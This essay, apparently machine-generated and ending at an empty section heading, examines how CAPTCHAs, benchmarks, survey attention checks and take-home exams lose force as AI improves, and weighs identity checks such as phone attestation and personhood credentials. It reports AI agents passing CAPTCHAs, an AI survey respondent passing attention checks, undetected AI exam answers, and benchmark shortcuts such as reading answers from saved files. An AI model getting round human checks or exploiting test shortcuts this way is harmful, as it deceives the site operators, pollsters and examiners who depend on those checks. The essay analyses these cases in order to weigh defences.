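1. The best published score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. In log-odds, this is a rise from −3.5 to 3.1, or 6.6 units in 18 months.
2. That is about 0.37 units a month.
3. ARC-AGI-3 started at roughly 1% in March 2026. To reach 50%, it had to rise by 4.6 units.
4. At 0.37 units a month, this would take about 12.5 months, until spring 2027.

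GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup on 3 September 2026, when the projection would have given about 7%. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 70% in November, within eight months of the launch.

The calculation even used ARC-AGI-2 results from later in 2026, which nobody had in March. A forecaster at the time could have used only the rise from 3% to 37.6% between May and December 2025. Projecting that slightly higher rate, 0.42 units a month, would have put the 50% mark in early 2027, still several months too late.

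The main mistake was to treat one test's rate of progress as the rate for AI in general. The other ARC versions had very different rates. On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose from 20% in 2020 to 88% in late 2024, or about 0.06 units a month. At that rate, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 would have reached 50% in 2032. The actual rate on ARC-AGI-3 up to September was about 0.9 units a month. A range based on both earlier versions would have been one to six years, which does not include the true answer.

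ARC-AGI-3's scoring may also have made the rise steeper, because it squares the ratio of a good human player's moves to the model's. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, while one that needs only 20% more moves scores 69%.

Measurement details also had a surprisingly large effect. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, not 1%, and starting from 0.5% adds two months to the projection. The choice of setup makes a much bigger difference. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, a gap of 6.4 log-odds units, which is almost as much as ARC-AGI-2 scores rose in 18 months. The gap is this large partly because log-odds exaggerate differences near 100%, where a few wasted moves can change the figure by a whole unit.

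Two points from different models are weak evidence for a rate. The first ARC-AGI-2 score came from o3 and the last from GPT-6.2, which differ in training, reasoning time and running cost. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how wrong the projection might be. The scores in between show that progress slowed from about 0.43 units a month until July 2026 to only 0.15 from then until November, when few unsolved puzzles were left.

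Errors in a test can also slow or stop progress near the top of its scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update to the mathematics benchmark, released in June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after such a revision don't belong on the same curve. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about top scores before September 2026.

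### How well people have forecast benchmark scores

Human forecasters can consider information that a trend line leaves out, such as which models companies are about to release, but their forecasts can still be far too low. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. One of them was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which a model called Minerva reached in a single step from the earlier record.

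Forecasters also erred in the other direction, slightly overestimating progress on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate interference. In the second year, after the jump in MATH scores, some forecasters did much better on that test. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the June 2023 score of 69.6% was close to the middle of the range he had published a year earlier, and that the forecasts on Metaculus were about as good as his.

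A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in predicting world events). They estimated how likely AI systems were to reach certain results on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems went on to do all of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

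Across all 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered topics such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a program that continued the current trend. This is only limited support for trend lines, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

The best record of such forecasts comes from a survey that 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, took around the start of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

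| Benchmark | Task | Best score at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

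Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. But OpenAI's announcement of o3's results, made while the survey was open, helped many of the forecasters. Those results raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to the figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, when more than half of the year's rise on FrontierMath had already happened. The forecast was too low for OSWorld, which consists of things an ordinary office worker can do and is the closest of the five to a human-only test.

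The same people did worse when asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. They gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had expected that models would be unable to give non-experts much useful help.

Experts who made longer-range forecasts in late 2025 were far too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. It also reports that 23% of experts expected at least 90%, compared with only 6% of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*. GPT-6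 Astra had nearly solved the harder fourth tier by September 2026, so the easier tiers are unlikely to remain unsolved until 2030.

The forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, failed even faster. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly afterwards. The forecast was clearly too low, but a few lucky answers could account for part of the jump. As one reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different ones between them.

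The forecasts made in 2026 have mostly been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring, the panel's experts predicted AI would reliably complete software tasks 3.4 hours long by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one writer's list of ten things AI was unlikely to do that year. One was to play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. By June, Claude Fable had finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours, and the writer already considered the prediction wrong.

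Some forecasts have predicted too fast a pace. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, included predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's creators at the AI Futures Project, found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Assuming that AI will always beat the forecast would therefore also be a mistake.

Forecasters seem to make larger errors when scores are still low. The worst misses were on MATH in 2021 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025, when the best models scored about 7%. The accurate forecasts, for FrontierMath and for MATH in 2023, came mostly from people who had just seen a large jump in scores. Cybench doesn't fit this pattern well, since models already scored 35% and forecasters still predicted scores 20 points too low. But if the pattern is real, the lifetime of a new human-only test is hardest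 to predict at launch, when machines score close to zero and its designers most want to know how long it will last.

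## Whether the pattern supports a forecast

Even if nobody can say how long a new test will last, it may still be safe to predict that it will stop working. Von Ahn and colleagues expected this of their own CAPTCHAs. The argument behind such a prediction has four steps and a conclusion:

1. A human-only test works because present machines lack some ability that most people have.
2. Using the test gives someone a reason to build a machine that passes it.
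3. When people have such a reason, the gap closes within years, and sometimes within months.
4. The next test will be like the past ones.
5. So the next test will soon stop working too.

### Is the gap only a fact about present machines?

People have often believed that some gaps between humans and machines were permanent. In 1950, Turing listed things people said machines would never do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people had generalised from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose. Many of those machines' limitations came from having very little memory, and later machines had more.

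Turing also doubted that the "works and customs of mankind" were a good subject for generalizing from past cases. He compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English, so it would be silly to learn French. His criticism applies to anyone who has seen machines pass a dozen tests and concludes that they will pass every test. But the claim that the remaining gaps reflect the limits of present machines doesn't rest on counting cases, since people's success shows that the tests can be passed.

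This doesn't mean the gap will close soon. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was difficult or impossible to give computers a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, about 25 years later. The scientific ideas behind this mostly predated Moravec's book, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics processors. Progress in mobility has been even slower. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, although housework requires more than a one-year-old can do.

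### Does using a test put it under pressure?

Some tests protect nothing valuable and get little attention, so hardly anyone has a reason to beat them. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI sees this as an advantage of his team's chess-puzzle benchmark, since AI developers probably don't train for it. He would keep such tests moderately secret and not too prominent.

Publishing a failure can be enough to draw developers' attention to it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces surprising AI failures to missing mental abilities, such as monitoring one's own thinking. It concedes that future models may no longer fail on the example it gives, "perhaps even by publication of this article".

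If pressure to score well on a benchmark closes the gap between machines and humans, the most heavily used benchmarks should saturate fastest. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older, and the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age. How often AI developers had reported scores on a benchmark was not significantly related to its saturation either.

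This result is only moderate evidence against the argument. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports entered the sample only if they appeared in at least five reports, so the study mostly compared popular benchmarks with very popular ones. It also measured whether a benchmark still separates models from each other, not from people.

The conclusion can also be true of a test that nobody is trying to beat, because models can pass it as a side effect of other work. The companies whose models passed the San Diego Turing test, for example, were trying to build useful assistants.

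### Five ways for a test to fall

When a test no longer separates humans from machines, the designer's options depend on why. The table lists five causes and shows, for each, whether fresh items, meaning new questions of the same kind and difficulty, would restore the gap.

| Cause | Example | Would fresh items restore the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines trained on the test's own items | Some language models on school arithmetic | Yes |
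| The test produced training data | WinoGrande's questions helped a model pass the older Winograd schemas | Only if they differ enough from that data |
| The items contain shortcuts | "Repaired" goes with "roof" more often than with "tree" | Only if designers remove the shortcuts |
| Machines improved in general | Commercial chatbots passed a five-minute Turing test | No |
| Attackers went round the test | Spammers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs | No |

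Several causes can operate at once. A program can't simply memorise the answers to most CAPTCHAs, because the site generates a new puzzle for each visitor, but it can still train on thousands of puzzles of the same type.

### What fresh questions revealed about school arithmetic

The best-known experiment with new questions concerns GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models solved over 95% of them, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data. To check, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

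A lower score on new problems is informative only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, participants picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Other participants solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both sets.

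The models that gained most from familiarity with GSM8k scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Leakage inflated some scores but could not explain most of the models' success.

The strongest models might have held up because their developers had filtered the training data carefully, or because they were good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Only the largest of the French company Mistral's models showed no drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

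They also found that a model can become too closely fitted to a test without memorising it. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop showed little sign of having seen the problems. Its developers had trained it with a program that graded each step of its reasoning, and that program may have passed on information about how to solve GSM8k.

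### Practice that fresh questions can't detect

A model that has practised on thousands of similar problems will do better on old and new ones alike, so the comparison with GSM1k would miss the effect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured it in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by comparing 56 language models, adjusting for the computing used to train each. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8k.

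The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of question. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, apparently because they had already had much of this training. In another experiment, newer models had no clear lead on two tests of science and common sense until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that the lead came from training on the format, since memorised answers would have helped in the original format too.

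Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating, and it does make a model better at multiple-choice questions. Some of the progress may also be general, because models trained with more computing still scored higher after all the models had been given practice. But someone who saw only the rising scores would have overestimated how much newer models had improved for the same amount of computing.

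### The same question for scientific code

CORE-Bench Hard, a more recent case, requires an agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. This is expert work, so it isn't a human-only test, but researchers have investigated unusually carefully why agents came to score so well on it. Once agents were scoring close to 100%, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues examined the records of what the agents had done (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

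Twenty tasks allowed a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a saved output file instead of running the code. There were also 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key and tasks that no one could solve. Earlier agents had not got far enough to expose most of these problems.

Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all 39, and several others missed only one. The high scores should have fallen sharply on this version if they had come mainly from shortcuts.

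The researchers then assembled 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, to see whether agents had only adapted to the original subjects. Twelve versions of one agent, with different models and settings, scored between 84% and 100%. So neither shortcuts nor familiarity with particular fields explains much of the agents' success.

General progress is the most likely remaining explanation, but the evidence has gaps. With only 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%. The researchers also dropped five tasks as faulty after examining agents' wrong answers, which tends to raise scores even when every removal is justified. Because the new tasks have the same format as the old ones, practice with the format would improve scores on both. Results also depended heavily on the harness, with GPT-5.4 solving 95% of the corrected tasks in one harness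 and 51% in another.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) makes a different criticism, that CORE-Bench takes its tasks from projects whose results were already reproducible. Nadgir and colleagues partly address this with an experiment on 20 other papers, some of which had not been confirmed as reproducible. Five of the researchers took about half as long when an agent helped them, and in 19 of 25 assisted attempts the agent needed no human help after the initial setup. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it measures time saved better than correctness.

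### Why the cause matters

If machines pass a test because they trained on its items, its designer can write more items of the same kind and keep them secret. If machines have acquired the underlying ability, new items won't help, and the designer has to find a different ability that machines still lack. ARC-AGI-2 restored the gap between human and machine scores for a while, but its puzzles were not just new examples of the old type.

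General progress is harder to distinguish from training on a very wide range of tasks. Burnham suggests keeping two unrelated tests hidden, such as one on routine office work and one on video games, and watching whether scores on both rise together. He points out that even this could mislead, because a developer might happen to buy training material that resembles one of the tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) observes that many abilities are increasingly improving together. General progress would produce this pattern, but so would developers training on more kinds of task at once. In either case, test designers can rely less on switching to a similar type of puzzle.

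### How quickly do gaps close under pressure?

The claim that gaps close within years when people try to close them could become impossible to refute, because whenever machines keep failing a test, a defender can say that nobody tried hard enough. To avoid this, we have to judge the effort separately from the result. The Loebner Prize's main award, still unclaimed after almost three decades, counts against the claim, but its entrants had far fewer resources than today's AI companies. The record better supports a narrower claim, that gaps have recently closed fast when large companies worked on the ability being tested.

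A reader commenting on the forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* suggested one possible reason why gaps close so suddenly. For any given skill, such as recognising objects, the tasks people find easy and those they find very hard may lie close together on a scale that runs from trivial to impossible. Steadily improving machines would then fail nearly all of these tasks for years, but pass most of them soon after reaching that part of the scale. This would explain the long flat stretches and steep rises in many benchmark records. It is a conjecture, since nobody has measured difficulty on such a scale.

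### Remembering the falls and forgetting the survivors

The list of past tests may be biased, because a surprising defeat is more memorable than a test that still works. AI as Normal Technology makes this objection to Moravec's paradox, the popular rule that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. AI researchers pay attention to tasks that fit the rule and ignore those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If we leave out those two groups, the remaining tasks will fit the rule whether or not it is true.

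The forum post on Moravec's paradox likewise concludes that we can infer little about how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for people. If so, the fact that people find a test easy doesn't suggest either that machines will soon pass it or that they won't.

About half of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were not saturated, even among those more than five years old. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1% in July 2026. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.

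However, a test that has stayed unsolved for only a few months is weak evidence that tests last. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to nearly solved in under six months. The visual tasks may soon be solved too, since the July results don't include GPT-6 or its successors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also from July, cites 2025 results to present ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages, but GPT-5.6 nearly solved it that month.

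The record also leaves out tests that machines passed too early. The designers of the 27 new CAPTCHA families discarded candidates that their test model could solve too often, so these were never recorded as tests with a lifetime of zero. Leaving them out makes tests seem to last longer than they do, the opposite of the bias from forgetting tests that survived. We can't tell which bias is larger without a list of every test anyone tried to build.

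### Will machines stay uneven?

Several writers expect AI to remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* argues that we should expect extreme unevenness to continue. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* calls jaggedness a key feature of AI and notes that models good at very hard mathematics could still be bad at fairly simple visual puzzles.

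If they are right, designers will probably keep finding things that people can do and machines can't. But any particular test can still stop working, because machines' weaknesses change. Difficult mathematics was a well-known weakness until recently. The unevenness of machines' abilities is therefore a better reason to expect that someone can build another test than to expect the current one to last.

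The next test is less predictable because it might rely on a gap between humans and machines in an area where progress is slow. A test that required visitors to fold laundry would probably outlast another picture puzzle, but a website can't easily administer one. Online tests meant to admit only humans have to fit on a screen and take little time, and machines have improved quickly under those conditions.

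### Cost and adapting defenders

Cost can still protect a test that machines can pass, if an attempt costs more than passing is worth. The protection depends on the cheapest way to pass. In the CORE-Bench study, two agents had the same accuracy of 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run. A website owner who estimated the cost of an attack from the more expensive agent would have overestimated the protection. People paid to solve puzzles may be cheaper still, as they were for the CAPTCHA families of February 2026.

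Test makers adapt too. Burnham thinks people who see benchmarks as doomed have overreacted to a recent jump in what models can do. He says that if someone spends half a day trying to get AI to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can become a benchmark. The host of Epoch AI's podcast objected that models might saturate a test before its makers finish it. Burnham suggested releasing a small trial version first and dropping the project if models already do well. His colleague Tom Adamczewski added that AI also speeds up building benchmarks, and guessed that it roughly doubled his own pace.

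This optimism applies only partly to tests meant to keep machines out. A CAPTCHA has to be a task that almost anyone can do in seconds, so its designer can't switch to tasks that take an expert weeks, as a benchmark designer can. Retrained text detectors show that defenders can keep up for a while without making the test harder for people, though in that case false accusations also increased. Defenders who have to keep replacing the test can still expect each version to work only for a limited time.

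### A change of pace

How long past tests lasted is a poor guide to the future if AI progress speeds up or slows down. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) describes disagreements about both possibilities. Progress might slow because current methods run into limits on reliability and memory, or because further training brings diminishing gains. AI might also speed up its own development, and by 2025 Google had used Gemini to make model training 1% faster.

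AI systems' rapid success on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't suggest that progress slowed over the following year and a half, but it doesn't establish what will happen next. Burnham expects a large jump in ability every 18 months or so, but says nobody can know when the next one will come. A test launched just before a jump could be beaten within weeks, but might last more than a year if launched just after one.

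### What the argument supports

We can be fairly confident that a test will eventually stop keeping machines out if it relies only on a current gap between human and machine ability and remains worth passing. This confidence rests more on the many ways a test can fail than on the number of past cases. Even if a designer prevents memorisation and removes every shortcut, general progress in AI or paid human solvers can still defeat the test. But the forecast doesn't include a date, so it is little help to someone who needs to know whether a test will hold for the next two years.

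The record supports only a rough forecast of how long a test will last. If we treat the 13 tests with measured lifetimes as a sample and count each unbeaten one for as long as it held, a little over half would last longer than two years and a little over a third longer than five. These fractions are uncertain because the sample is small and not random. The shortest lifetimes were six months or less, so a website that checks its test against new models only once a year could be unprotected for months without knowing it.

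## Checks that rest on identity instead of ability

A website owner who keeps having to replace puzzles can instead ask visitors for something they have, such as an approved phone, or for proof that a trusted organisation vouches for them. A bar does the same when it asks for an identity card. A program can't get either of these by becoming better at puzzles. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to register with PyPI, it eventually got through the CAPTCHA but never obtained a phone number.

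The main technical tool for checking identity is attestation, in which a device or issuer vouches for the holder cryptographically, regardless of the holder's abilities. It depends on a secret key that others can't copy. A check without such a key may be no better than a puzzle, even if it involves the visitor's body. James (2026), in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*, reports that testers passed Google's experimental hand check with a stock photo.

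### How a phone proves what it is

Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes how an Android phone can prove to an outside service that it holds a key in secure hardware:

1. The phone contains a signing key in a protected part of its hardware, and Google's own root key vouches for that signing key through a chain of certificates.
2. The service sends the phone a fresh random number.
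3. The phone creates a new key that can't leave the hardware. It also produces a signed certificate that contains the random number and describes the key and the state of the phone, such as whether its owner has unlocked it to install other software.
4. The service follows the certificates back to Google's root key and checks that the random number matches, so an attacker can't reuse an old certificate.
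5. The service checks that Google hasn't revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key leaked.

If every step succeeds, the check shows that a genuine phone in a certain state has just responded, but not that anyone was holding it. Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that a phone can produce the certificate without its user authenticating. A service can require a key that works only after a fingerprint or screen-lock code, but this shows only that someone was able to unlock the phone.

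### Google's QR code

In April 2026 Google launched Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA, which includes a new check for suspicious visitors. The website shows a QR code, and the visitor scans it with a phone and, on Android, presses a button to confirm. Google Cloud says the verification then happens in the phone's protected hardware. Android phones need Google Play services installed, and iPhones need a fairly recent version of iOS.

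Zhen and Hamilton (2025), in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, give Google's best argument for the check. Suppose 10,000 customers each send an AI agent to buy one item from a new release, while a scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock. The two groups look the same to an ordinary security system, and a puzzle can't separate them because the customers' agents are no less able than the scalper's. Counting the people or phones behind the agents can tell the groups apart. Zhen and Hamilton say that faking a separate person and phone for each purchase would be "economically unviable".

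Whether that is true depends on how often each phone may pass. *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged* (Kushnir, 2026), written for a company that sells a competing CAPTCHA, puts the price of a suitable Android phone at about $30. If one phone passed 100 checks a day for a year, each pass would cost less than a tenth of a cent, about what it cost in 2010 to have a person solve a CAPTCHA. If each phone could open only one account on a site, an attacker would need another phone for every account. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) reports a 51% average reduction in account takeovers, but that figure is for the whole platform and doesn't show how well the QR check works.

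Google describes the QR code check as experimental on its support page and offers picture and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. A program can choose those puzzles too, so the check adds little protection while they remain available. Removing them would close this gap but shut out everyone without a suitable phone.

### Who gets shut out, and who decides

Apart from people with no smartphone, those most at risk of exclusion use versions of Android without Google's software. CyberInsider names GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS, which many people choose for privacy. Kushnir says that GrapheneOS phones can't pass the check, but GrapheneOS's developers, who are more likely to know, say in *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* that it currently works if the user installs Google Play in a restricted form. They mainly object to what Google could require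 later.

Google already makes such decisions for Android apps through its Play Integrity service, which rates how far an app can trust a phone. GrapheneOS complains that this service rejects its system but accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years. In May 2025, Google restricted the highest rating on recent Android versions to phones updated within the past year. Google estimates in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that this reduced top ratings by about 14.5%. The phones that lost the rating still had human owners. A website that relies on Google's QR check gives Google similar power over its visitors.

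Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, compares the check to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal under which browsers would have attested to the software on a visitor's computer. Google dropped that proposal after public criticism. The digital-rights group EFF, which published the article, fears that sites could use attestation to turn away people who block ads. The objection about control applies to both schemes, but the fear about ad blocking fits the 2023 proposal better because the QR check examines the phone, not the browser on the visitor's computer.

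Critics also worry about tracking, because limiting how often a phone passes requires recognising it when it returns. Kushnir argues that Google learns which phone visited which site and when, though he infers this from the design and has no evidence of what Google stores. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, reveals less because it lets a site accept a token from a trusted issuer without learning anything unique about the visitor. But someone still has to decide who gets tokens, so the standard lists discriminatory treatment and centralization among the issues to consider.

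Governments are also adopting attestation. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the European Union's age-verification project requires it so that people can't copy a proof of age to another device.

### One credential per person

A phone doesn't reliably indicate a separate person, since one person can own fifty phones. *Personhood credentials* (Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at every service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms.

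These two requirements seem to conflict, but cryptography can reconcile them. In a common design, the person's phone creates a secret number k. The issuer checks that the person is real and hasn't enrolled before, then signs a disguised version of k. To join a service called s, the phone calculates a pseudonym

N = H(k, s)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that N comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing the secret. If the same person tries to open a second account, N comes out the same and the service can refuse. A different service has a different name, so it gets a pseudonym that looks unrelated.

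The mathematics guarantees only that the issuer signed the credential. An issuer can still enrol people who don't exist, through corruption or carelessness, or unfairly refuse real applicants. Adler and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers, but this weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone with credentials from five issuers can open five accounts on a service that accepts them all.

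The best-known attempt at such a scheme is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before. World's app is now widely available, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). In September 2026, World also released free tools for zero-knowledge proofs (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026).

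World began offering its check to Zoom's business customers in October, so that people on a call can prove they aren't deepfakes. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that some of the first partners, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's digital currency. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of independent demand. In 2025 Brazil's data-protection authority stopped World from paying people for iris scans, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected there.

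### When credentials change hands

A person can sell their credential to someone who runs AI agents, and the agents get in because the credential is genuine. This has already happened on a small scale. In May 2023, TechCrunch reported a black market in China for World credentials that people in other countries had obtained. The limit of one per person still helps, because a worker can solve over a hundred puzzles an hour but has only one credential to sell. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on one site needs 10,000 sellers. A site can make selling harder by requiring a new face scan at each visit, though some people would do the scans for a fee.

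An identity check confirms who is speaking, so it doesn't help if that person is relaying a machine's answers. A job applicant on a Zoom call can prove that they are human and then read out whatever a chatbot suggests, without the employer knowing.

The opposite problem arises when an agent acts with its owner's permission. A shop that requires a human to be present would turn away a customer's shopping agent, even though the customer wants to pay. The shop has more reason to ask who is responsible for the agent and what the owner has allowed it to do than whether a human is present. *Instead of picture puzzles*, from heise online, describes how agents could prove their identity cryptographically under new standards such as Web Bot Auth. A shop might then let a verified agent look up prices but apply stricter rules when it tries to pay. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human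 to banking and AI agents*, reports that World is offering agent verification to banks. Here too, someone has to keep the list of approved agents. Tsai quotes a critic who objects that a similar scheme by the internet company Cloudflare makes developers apply for permission to use the open web.

Stealing, reselling or delegating a credential doesn't require a more capable model, so how long an identity check keeps working depends less directly on AI progress than it does for a puzzle. An issuer can also undo some failures by revoking a stolen key, but there is no comparable fix once programs can read distorted words.

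AI progress could still weaken identity checks. Adler and colleagues based their proposal on two things AI systems couldn't do: pass as people offline and break the best cryptography. Like any human-only test, the proposal depends on the limits of present machines. More capable systems might also find flaws in the software that protects a phone's keys, or trick people into giving up their credentials. Kushnir notes that QR checks could make people easier to trick by getting them used to scanning codes on websites, some of which will be fraudulent.

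### Online surveys

Survey researchers have relied on attention checks, such as an item that tells the respondent to choose "strongly disagree", to catch careless people and later bots. Sean Westwood's 2025 *PNAS* paper, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, describes an AI respondent he built that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It kept to an invented biography, remembered its earlier answers and wrote in a style that suited its supposed level of education.

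Adding more checks would hardly help, because at that rate the AI respondent would pass five in a row 99% of the time if its errors are independent. Running it cost about five cents per survey, while a person might earn $1.50 for completing one, so anyone paid per response had a reason to use such a program. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

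Pollsters can respond by verifying each participant's identity or by inviting people from a list of home addresses. Either method would stop one operator from posing as hundreds of respondents, but a verified participant could still give the questions to a chatbot. When Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed users of an online research platform, 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

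### Take-home essays and exams

A take-home essay no longer reliably shows what a student can do if a model can write it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised exams in five psychology modules at a British university. The markers missed 94% of them and on average graded them half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Software detectors catch more machine-written text than the markers did, but a detector's result alone isn't enough to settle an accusation.

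Many teachers have gone back to supervised writing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen more than 30% in a year at Texas A&M University, nearly 50% at the University of Florida, and 80% over two years at the University of California, Berkeley. These figures show the direction of change but don't measure how many courses had changed their exams. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most remote exams from March 2026 because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating.

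A supervised exam still tests ability, but the invigilator also confirms whose ability it is by checking the student's identity and watching them write. An oral exam does the same and lets the examiner ask follow-up questions, though it takes far more staff time. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours. If the exam takes place over video, a student can read answers from another screen. Neither kind of exam replaces a research essay that takes several weeks, because nobody can watch a student for that long.

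## AI safeguards and evaluations that depend on what models cannot do

A supervised exam works however good chatbots become, but checking identities doesn't show an AI company whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. The company has to test what the model can do, and many of its safety decisions rely on the model failing.

### What makes a safeguard capability-gated

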